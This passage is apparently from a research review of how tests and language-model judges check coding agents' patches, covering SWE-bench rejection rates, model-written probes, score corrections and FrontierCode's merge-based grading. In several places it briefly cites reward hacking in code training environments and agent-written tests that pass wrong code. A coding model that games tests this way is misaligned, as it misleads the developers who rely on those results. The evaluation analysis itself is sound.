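The second rule is right about every patch, but training favours the first because it matches more labels. The same happens without training if a developer tries several prompts or models and keeps the one that agrees best with the tests.

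Real training data cover many issues, and the judge usually doesn't see the tests, so it can't learn the exact gaps in each test suite. Instead, it learns which kinds of patch tend to pass. If 60% of half-finished fixes pass their tests, a well-fitted judge will give such a fix a 60% chance of being correct, even if none of them is. But if the tests catch half-finished fixes on most issues, the judge may learn to reject them, including the double-space patch, despite its label. Training on test results should therefore mainly teach a judge to accept the kinds of fault that tests often miss.

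More data from the same tests would not solve the problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, whereas random labelling errors would partly cancel out. That study covers models learning to write short programs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the same danger for coding agents, which learn incorrect behaviour if tests reward it.

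Over-strict tests distort training in the opposite direction. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* explains that if tests reject some reasonable patches and accept others, training favours the ones that happen to match details the task never specified. A judge trained on the same labels could learn to prefer patches that follow the developers' own habits.

### Verifiers scored by the same tests

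*R2E-Gym* compares a verifier that reads code with one that runs it. An agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and each verifier chose one of them. The verifier that reads code was a 14-billion-parameter model trained on successful and unsuccessful attempts, and its choices resolved 42.8% of the issues. The other used a second model to write new tests, and preferred patches that passed the most of them without breaking the project's existing tests. Its choices resolved 43.7%, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt by the agent.

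When the researchers trained a reading verifier on the final patches without the record of the agent's work, the patches it chose resolved only 37.6% of the tasks. Most of the verifier's advantage over a single attempt therefore depended on that record.

All these percentages come from the benchmark's tests. If a verifier chose the double-space patch over one that uses `split()`, its score would not change. The comparison therefore shows how well each verifier predicts test results, but not whether either rejects wrong patches that pass.

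Judges without special training have this limit too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training, to compare attempts by agents running on three different models and score each attempt on a 20-point scale. The method averages all 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability Gemini gives each one, instead of using only the most likely score. For example, if the probability is split about evenly between 14 and 15, the result is about 14.5. Averaging avoids most ties between similar attempts.

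The three agents resolved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on average, and the best of them resolved 76.8%. The verifier's choices resolved 78.2%, and perfect choices would have resolved 84.4%. The verifier achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the agents' average, but only 1.4 points, or seven issues, over always using the best agent.

Kwok and colleagues tested different scales, criteria and numbers of repetitions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by measuring how often the verifier preferred successful attempts to failed ones. The model was not trained on those results, but the choice of settings could still favour agreement with the benchmark's checks. One criterion is also whether the logs contain signs of failure, so the verifier may give a high score because the agent's own tests passed. *SWE-RM* (2025), which does train a code-reading verifier, also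 evaluates it by the resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified.

For *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) collected 720 patches, one passing and one failing for each of 360 issues from SWE-rebench, a large set of GitHub tasks. They call the recorded test outcome "not a complete judgment" of whether a patch is secure, maintainable or correct.

Four models estimated the probability that each patch would fail, and the researchers used the test outcomes of some patches to adjust these estimates. After this adjustment, half of the patches with a score of 50% should fail the tests, but the share that are wrong can differ. For example, if half the patches in a sample failed, and all of those and 15% of the passing patches were wrong, 57.5% of the sample would be wrong, although a perfectly adjusted score would average 50%.

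The models' estimates also changed when the prompt said that accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The estimate for the same patch moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the relative harm of the two errors should affect only the decision. For three of the four models, the change was clearly larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

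No study here compares two judges that differ only in whether they were trained on weak or strengthened tests. Testing both on human-labelled patches would show how much training on the weak tests leads a judge to repeat their errors.

### Letting the judge write its own test

A judge can also write a new test for the patch in front of it. Guo and colleagues call such a test a probe, and built a reviewing system around it:

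1. The system rejects the submission if the agent changed no code.
2. It rejects the patch if a program that inspects the code finds an error the patch introduced, such as a name that the code uses but never defines.
3. A model reads the issue and the patch and writes a probe. The system runs it on the code as it was before the patch and keeps it only if it fails because the requested behaviour is missing.
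4. The system runs the probe on the patched code. It accepts the patch if the probe passes and rejects it if the probe fails.
5. If there is no usable probe, Llama-3.1-8B reviews the patch five times. The majority decides, and the system can also return "uncertain".

Running the probe on the old code ensures that the probe detects some of the reported problem, but not that it detects all of it. The table shows four possible probes for the `initials` function and the two wrong patches from the original example. One patch shrinks double spaces, and the other returns only the first and last initials.

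| Name in the probe | Old code | Double-space patch | First-and-last patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace, with two spaces | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ada Lovelace, with three spaces | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Ada King Lovelace, with single spaces | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ada King Lovelace, with two spaces after Ada | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The first probe has the same gap as the benchmark's test and accepts both wrong patches. The second goes beyond the example in the issue and so exposes the double-space patch. The third would expose the other patch, but the system discards this probe because the old code handled that name correctly. Discarding such probes is a serious restriction, since half of the certainly incorrect patches in the PatchDiff study fixed the reported problem but broke something else. The fourth probe catches such a fault only because it combines a middle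 name with the spacing bug.

Two Django issues show how this works. In django-10914, uploaded files could get different access permissions depending on how Django had stored them temporarily. The probe saved one file from memory and another from a temporary file, then checked that both had the same permissions. It failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, so the system accepted the patch, which also passed the benchmark's tests.

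In django-12308, the probe also failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, but the benchmark's tests rejected that patch. The probe was a fair test, since it passed on the reference patch too, but it checked only part of the required behaviour.

### How reliable the probes were

Guo and colleagues tested the finished system on 121 of the GPT-5.4 agent's patches. When a probe failed on the patched code, the patch was faulty 82% of the time, but when a probe passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time.

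About 30% of all patches that changed any code were acceptable, so a passing probe was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable. Both rates are very uncertain because they rest on few patches. The published counts fit 9 correct rejections out of 11 and 3 correct acceptances out of 10.

The whole system rejected 76% of the faulty patches, but also 66% of the acceptable ones (21 of 32). Llama-3.1-8B made 19 of those 21 false rejections, because the earlier steps left 85 of the 121 patches for it to decide. On 59 patches by a second agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system rejected 80% of the faulty patches and 67% of the acceptable ones.

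The model that wrote the probes had read the patch, so it might have copied the agent's mistakes. Guo and colleagues checked 32 patches they had used to design the system and found no probe that passed on the agent's patch but failed on the reference patch. Probes written without seeing the patch did worse. The main problem was probes that demanded too much or too little.

Other studies find that model-written tests are often poor. In *R2E-Gym*, many generated tests failed to reproduce the bug or failed on the correct solution. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the leading correct and incorrect patches. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

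Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that coding agents made to test files in GitHub projects. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained only weak checks or none. For example, some ran a function without comparing its result with an expected value. That figure overstates the problem, because many of the files already had checks that the agents left unchanged. In newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Banik and colleagues also cite experiments in which models often wrote tests for what a program did rather than what it should do, so the tests passed even when the program was wrong.

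A judge can't reliably tell whether a new test works just by reading it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers eight tasks whose tests accepted patches that didn't solve the problem. Models wrote new tests to block those patches, and a judge reported that seven of the eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Most of the new tests failed on the reference patch, and none of the other setups in the study repaired more than two tasks.

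In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the developers' tests caught faults that the probes missed. The experiment's labels can't establish whether probes also catch faults that the developers' tests miss. The Claude reviewers who could write and run their own tests caught up to 55% of the wrong patches that had passed, which is some evidence that probes can. PatchDiff and SWE-ABS had an important advantage over both the probes and the Claude reviewers, since they could check the expected result of each new test against the reference patch.

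### Combining judges with tests

The judge that Shi and colleagues tested rejected 219 of 504 passing patches, so it did not merely repeat the test results.

A judge's rejection doesn't prove that the tests were wrong. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examines cases where judges rejected functions that had passed their tests. In a few cases the function was faulty, but in 19% the judge had misunderstood the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, another model agreed with the judges on about half of the passing patches that most judges had rejected, but nobody has yet checked its verdicts.

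If judges and tests make different mistakes, using both should work better than using either alone. *R2E-Gym* provides the clearest measurement:

| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading verifier | 42.8% |
| Test-running verifier | 43.7% |
| Reading verifier and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Reading verifier, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
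| Perfect choice among 26 attempts | 64.4% |

The combined method keeps only the patches that the reading verifier scores highest, then removes those that do worse on the project's existing tests. It ranks the rest by how many generated tests they pass and breaks ties by reading score. If two patches both pass eight tests, the one with a reading score of 0.9 ranks above the one with 0.4, and a patch that passes only seven ranks below both.

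Each verifier alone achieved about 30% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, and combining them achieved 55%. The tests and the reading verifier each distinguish patches that the other rates equally. Shortlisting patches by their reading scores also limits the damage from bad generated tests and accounts for 1.2 points of the final score.

These gains are still measured by counting every patch that passes the benchmark as correct. They may also come partly from using the project's existing tests, since some of those are probably among the pass-to-pass tests that decide the final score. The result is good evidence that the two methods complement each other, but it doesn't measure how many wrong patches the combination would catch among those that pass the benchmark's tests.

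Adding a second judge that only reads the code helped less in Kudum and colleagues' study, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly. Combining each reviewer's estimate with one from Gemini 3.5 Flash reduced wrong decisions by about 4 per 100 patches on average. The combinations were still wrong on 35% to 43% of the patches, while rejecting every patch would have been wrong on 50%. The second estimate barely helped the strongest reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.5. Judges that read the same code may make the same mistakes, and the Claude study suggests they may also have memorized the same developers' fix.

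Kudum and colleagues also tested whether the judge itself should combine the evidence. They showed reviewers a card that read either WARNING or CLEAR and stated how reliable it was. Suppose a reviewer thinks a patch has a 30% chance of failing and then sees a warning from a source that is right 80% of the time, for good and bad patches alike. If the warning is independent of the reviewer's own evidence, the odds of failure should be multiplied by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4:

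- 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
- The new odds are 0.43 × 4 = 1.71.
- The new probability is 1.71 / 2.71 = 63%.

A program that applied this rule gave more accurate estimates than the reviewers in 11 of 12 cases, across four reviewers and three levels of reliability. The reviewers also reacted differently to the same card. Guo and colleagues report a more basic error by Llama-3.1-8B, which said that the tests had failed for 10 of 61 correct patches when the results it was given showed that they had passed.

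It therefore seems safer to keep the test results out of the judge's prompt and let a program combine the two verdicts. Suppose the tests pass 20 of 100 wrong patches and 95 of 100 correct ones. If an independent judge accepts half of the wrong patches and 94% of the correct ones, 10 wrong patches and about 89 correct ones would pass both checks. If knowing the test results led the judge to accept every patch that had passed, all 20 wrong patches would still get through.

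## How review changes reported success rates

A second check rejects 8% to 77% of patches that had passed their tests, depending on the study. The table lists the main results from lowest to highest. It leaves out verdicts by judges that only read the patch, and UTBoost's percentages, which cover only issues already known to have weak tests.

| Study | Patches | Who or what re-checked them | Standard | Share rejected |
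|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 | Tests generated for each patch | Meets the stated requirements | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, three agents from 2024 | Developers' tests, PatchDiff and the researchers | Behaves correctly (doubtful patches accepted) | 11% |
| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified, top 30 agents of late 2025 | Generated tests, corrected by hand | Passes every strengthened test | 20% |
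| *Revisiting SWE-Bench* | Original SWE-bench, SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Researchers reading the code | Behaves correctly | 31% |
| Mathai and colleagues | Linux kernel crashes, CrashFixer | Researchers | Treats the cause, as the developers' fix does | 52% |
| Shi and colleagues | Sanitizer bugs, Google's repair agent | Three engineers with a rubric | Valid and fit to pass code review | 62% |
| METR | SWE-bench Verified, five models from 2024–25 | Four maintainers | Fit to merge | 63% (45% adjusted) |
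| Zheng and colleagues | LLVM bugs, five models with two agents | One maintainer | Sound and worth submitting | 64% |
| Maddila and colleagues | Failing tests at Meta, Meta's repair agent | Meta's engineers | Acceptable to an engineer | 77% |

### Why the figures differ so much

The rejection rate seems to depend most on the standard reviewers apply. On SWE-bench, checks of a patch's behaviour rejected between 8% and 31% of passing patches, while METR's maintainers, who also cared about readability and conventions, rejected 63%. There is a similar contrast in the verdicts of the Google judge, which rejected 43.5% of all passing patches but only about 17% for functional faults.

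METR's figure is also the only one in the table adjusted for strict reviewing. If LLVM's maintainer was equally strict, the same adjustment would lower the LLVM figure to about 48%. The adjustment would make little sense for Google's figure, because Google's engineers used rubrics drafted from the reference patch, so that patch would nearly always pass.

The high LLVM and kernel figures probably have more to do with the type of bug. All the kernel reports and most of the LLVM ones concern crashes, and an agent can stop a crash by skipping the code that fails. SWE-bench issues more often require a particular result, which is harder to produce without a real fix.

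Shi and colleagues' sampling probably matters less. They took up to three passing patches per bug from 20 attempts, so a bug the agent rarely solved could count as much as one it solved every time. But their judge rejected 45% of the sampled patches and 43.5% of all 504, so the sample was not much worse than the full set.

Newer agents don't have clearly lower rejection rates. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate is 11% for agents from 2024, 20% for those from late 2025 and 8% for GPT-5.6, but each study used a different check. In the LLVM study, which used the same check throughout, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with the same agent lowered the rejection rate from 68% to 61%, a small change compared with the differences between checks.

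The two most comparable studies in the table are Wang and colleagues' and *SWE-ABS*, which used the same benchmark and similar standards but treated doubtful patches differently. Wang and colleagues' estimate would rise from 11% to 31% if every undecided patch were wrong, and the 20% in *SWE-ABS* falls within that range. The Google, LLVM, kernel and Meta figures cover other kinds of bugs and use other tests, so they can't be used to correct a SWE-bench score.

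### Correcting a reported score

Reviewers have found wrong patches that pass and correct patches that fail, so the correction has two parts:

true rate = pass rate × share of passing patches that are valid + fail rate × share of failing patches that are valid

This is simpler than correcting a judge's score, because a review of passing patches measures the share of valid ones directly.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks. Wang and colleagues' estimate implies that about 53 of those 60 patches (89%) are correct by a functional standard. Some of the 40 failing patches may be correct too. METR found a valid failing patch for 1 of 27 issues (3.7%), and applying that rate to the 40 failures adds about 1.5 tasks. The true success rate is then about 55%.

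If patches must be good enough to merge, METR's adjusted figure implies that 33 of the 60 passing patches (55%) qualify. Adjusting the 3.7% for strict reviewing in the same way raises it to 5.4%, which adds 2 tasks and brings the total to 35%. Without either adjustment, the total would be 24%.

If METR's figure is right, correct patches among the failures therefore hardly matter. But that figure is based on a single issue, and the true rate could be almost one in five, which would add 7 or 8 tasks under a functional standard. The number could be even higher, because when Aggarwal and Hu loosened over-strict tests, about a third of the failed patches by 30 leading agents passed. A third of this agent's 40 failures would be 13 tasks. Under a merge standard, a maintainer would also have to approve those patches, and if 55% were good enough, they would add 7 tasks.

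| | Functional standard | Merge standard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 60% | 60% |
| Valid passing patches only | 53% | 33% |
| With METR's rate of valid failing patches | 55% | 35% |
| If a third of failing patches behave correctly | 67% | 40% |

A third is probably too high for this agent. It is an upper limit even for Aggarwal and Hu's agents, which failed only about a quarter of their tasks, and an agent that fails 40% presumably has more failures that are its own fault. But the functional score would exceed 60% if more than 16.5% of the failing patches were correct, because these would outnumber the 6.6 wrong ones among the 60 that passed. With the 20% rejection rate from *SWE-ABS*, the threshold would be about 30%.

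A score of 60% almost certainly overstates how many of the agent's patches a maintainer would merge. For the merge rate to reach 60%, two-thirds of the patches that fail the tests would have to be fit to merge, a higher share than among those that pass. It is less certain that the score overstates how many bugs the agent can fix.

As scores rise, wrong patches that pass can distort them more than over-strict tests can. If an agent passes 95% of the tasks, over-strict tests can hide at most 5 percentage points of success, while removing wrong patches would lower its score by more than 10 points if 11% of its passing patches were wrong.

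The correction also assumes that the agent's patches are about as reliable as the ones reviewers examined. In *SWE-ABS*, 85% of the passing patches by OpenHands with GPT-5 also passed the strengthened tests, compared with 74% of those by the June 2025 version of Warp. Reviewing a sample of the agent's own patches is safer than using a figure from another study.

### Whether the ranking changes too

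Review rejects a larger share of some agents' passing patches than of others', so agents with similar scores often change places. All 30 agents in *SWE-ABS* changed rank, and one called Bloop rose from 25th to 14th. Even so, the *SWE-ABS* conference slides report a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change. With UTBoost's tests, which rejected far fewer patches, the correlation was 0.98.

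The ranking changed less on the *SWE-ABS* command-line leaderboard and in the LLVM study, where the original scores were far apart. The three agents in the PatchDiff study kept their ranking even when Wang and colleagues excluded every patch that behaved differently from the reference patch.

METR's results suggest a larger change. GPT-5, which had the worst code quality of the models, passed the tests on more tasks than three of the four Claude models, but it tied for the shortest time horizon when maintainers decided which patches succeeded. With 95 tasks per model, chance could explain part of GPT-5's drop.

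A large lead on a test-based benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence that one agent is better at fixing bugs, but a lead of two or three points is weak evidence. Neither is much evidence of which agent writes code that a maintainer would accept.

### What benchmarks could publish

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in response to faulty tests, while the makers of SWE-bench Pro repaired their tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks if one exists.

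A second score would show how much an agent's result depends on faulty tasks, but it would not show how many passing patches are wrong unless the cleaner subset also had stronger tests. Reviewing a small sample of passing patches would provide an estimate. If reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen passing patches and found 89 correct, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. For an agent with a score of 60%, the estimated share of tasks with a correct passing patch would be uncertain by about 4 points either way.

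### How FrontierCode grades for merging

Cognition's FrontierCode builds the merge standard into the benchmark instead of correcting for it afterwards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October 2026 that largely keeps the original grading method. Lu and colleagues describe how maintainers, programs and language models divide the work:

- Maintainers build tasks from their own projects and write the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They also decide which criteria are blockers, meaning faults that would stop them from merging a patch.
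- Programs run the project's tests, build and style checks, and can limit which files a patch changes and how many lines. They also run the agent's own tests on the old code, where those tests must fail. For the `initials` bug, a test that used only single spaces would not count, because the old code already passes it.
- Language models check code quality against the maintainer's written criteria. They can also check whether a change stays within the right part of a file.

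On some complex tasks, a language model also adapts the tests or the surrounding code to the agent's patch. In the pylint example, it could replace `get_annotation` in the test file with the agent's own function name, so the tests could check the diagram instead of stopping at the import. This prevents some unfair failures, but the model could make a test too lenient, as happened on a few tasks when Aggarwal and Hu had a model rewrite tests.

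A patch that violates any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Suppose the forty-line fix for `initials` returns the right answer for every name. It still scores zero if the maintainer made simplicity a blocker. Otherwise it loses only the marks for that criterion.

The published score is the average score of five attempts at each task, so it differs from the share of patches that pass. If three attempts score zero because they violate a blocker, and the other two score 90% and 80%, the published score is 34% but the pass rate is 40%. The pass rate is always at least as high as the published score because no patch can score more than 100%.

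### How Cognition checked the grading

Each task's author tested the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then by writing a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether it would fail. Cognition's agent, Devin, also looked for ways to cheat. The author then wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random selection themselves.

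This is more thorough than the screening of SWE-bench Verified, which did little about weak tests. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often the finished grading agrees with a maintainer who reviews the same agent's patch. This matters because a language model judges some of the criteria. Google's judge also used criteria that engineers had checked, and it still accepted 31% of the invalid patches. If FrontierCode's judges are similarly lenient about a blocker, some patches that a maintainer would refuse will pass.

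Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but they define the figure inconsistently. In one place, they say its false positive rate, which counts only wrong solutions that pass, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. In another, the figure covers all misclassifications, including correct solutions that fail. They also don't explain who decided which solutions were correct, so the figure is hard to interpret.

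Cognition made the standard stricter in version 2.0. The tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. Many criteria now concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if an issue reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. The partial scikit-learn fix in the PatchDiff study had this kind of fault.

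The new standard may also be higher than the one projects use. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found unusual cases that the original code handled badly. Some of the merged patches might therefore fail the benchmark, just as METR's maintainers rejected a third of the merged patches they saw. Without a score for those patches, nobody can adjust FrontierCode's results the way METR adjusted its own.

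### Current scores and who reports them

Cognition published these scores with version 2.0, using the effort setting at which each model did best. The scores for version 1.1 cover its 100 hardest tasks.

| | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
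| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In the new version, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 to 28 percentage points, mainly because the top two models lost about 10 points each while the others lost 19 to 27.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to the comparison Anthropic published when it released the model. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% in the same comparison. Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. At its maximum setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at its second-highest.

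Fable's score means that at least 49.1% of its attempts violated no blocker. FrontierCode's tasks are harder than SWE-bench's and its instructions are deliberately brief, so many of the failures may be patches that would also have failed ordinary tests. The score therefore doesn't imply that maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

The companies behind these figures have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic sells Claude, and Cognition sells Devin, which uses Claude, and trains models of its own. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition advertised its new model by citing its 50.0% score on FrontierCode 1.1. Outsiders can't easily check such results, because Lu and colleagues said they had no plans to release the tasks, to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode scores independently but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

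Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth when version 2.0 of the benchmark replaced 1.1, so the latest results don't suggest that the company favours it. There is also little sign that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks, since its lead over Kimi K3, the model it was built from, was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0.

When Cognition chooses models for Devin, its engineers use each new model for a day of real work and ask whether they would keep the code, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. The company doesn't rely on benchmark scores alone. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, says in the same piece that "we trust no eval".
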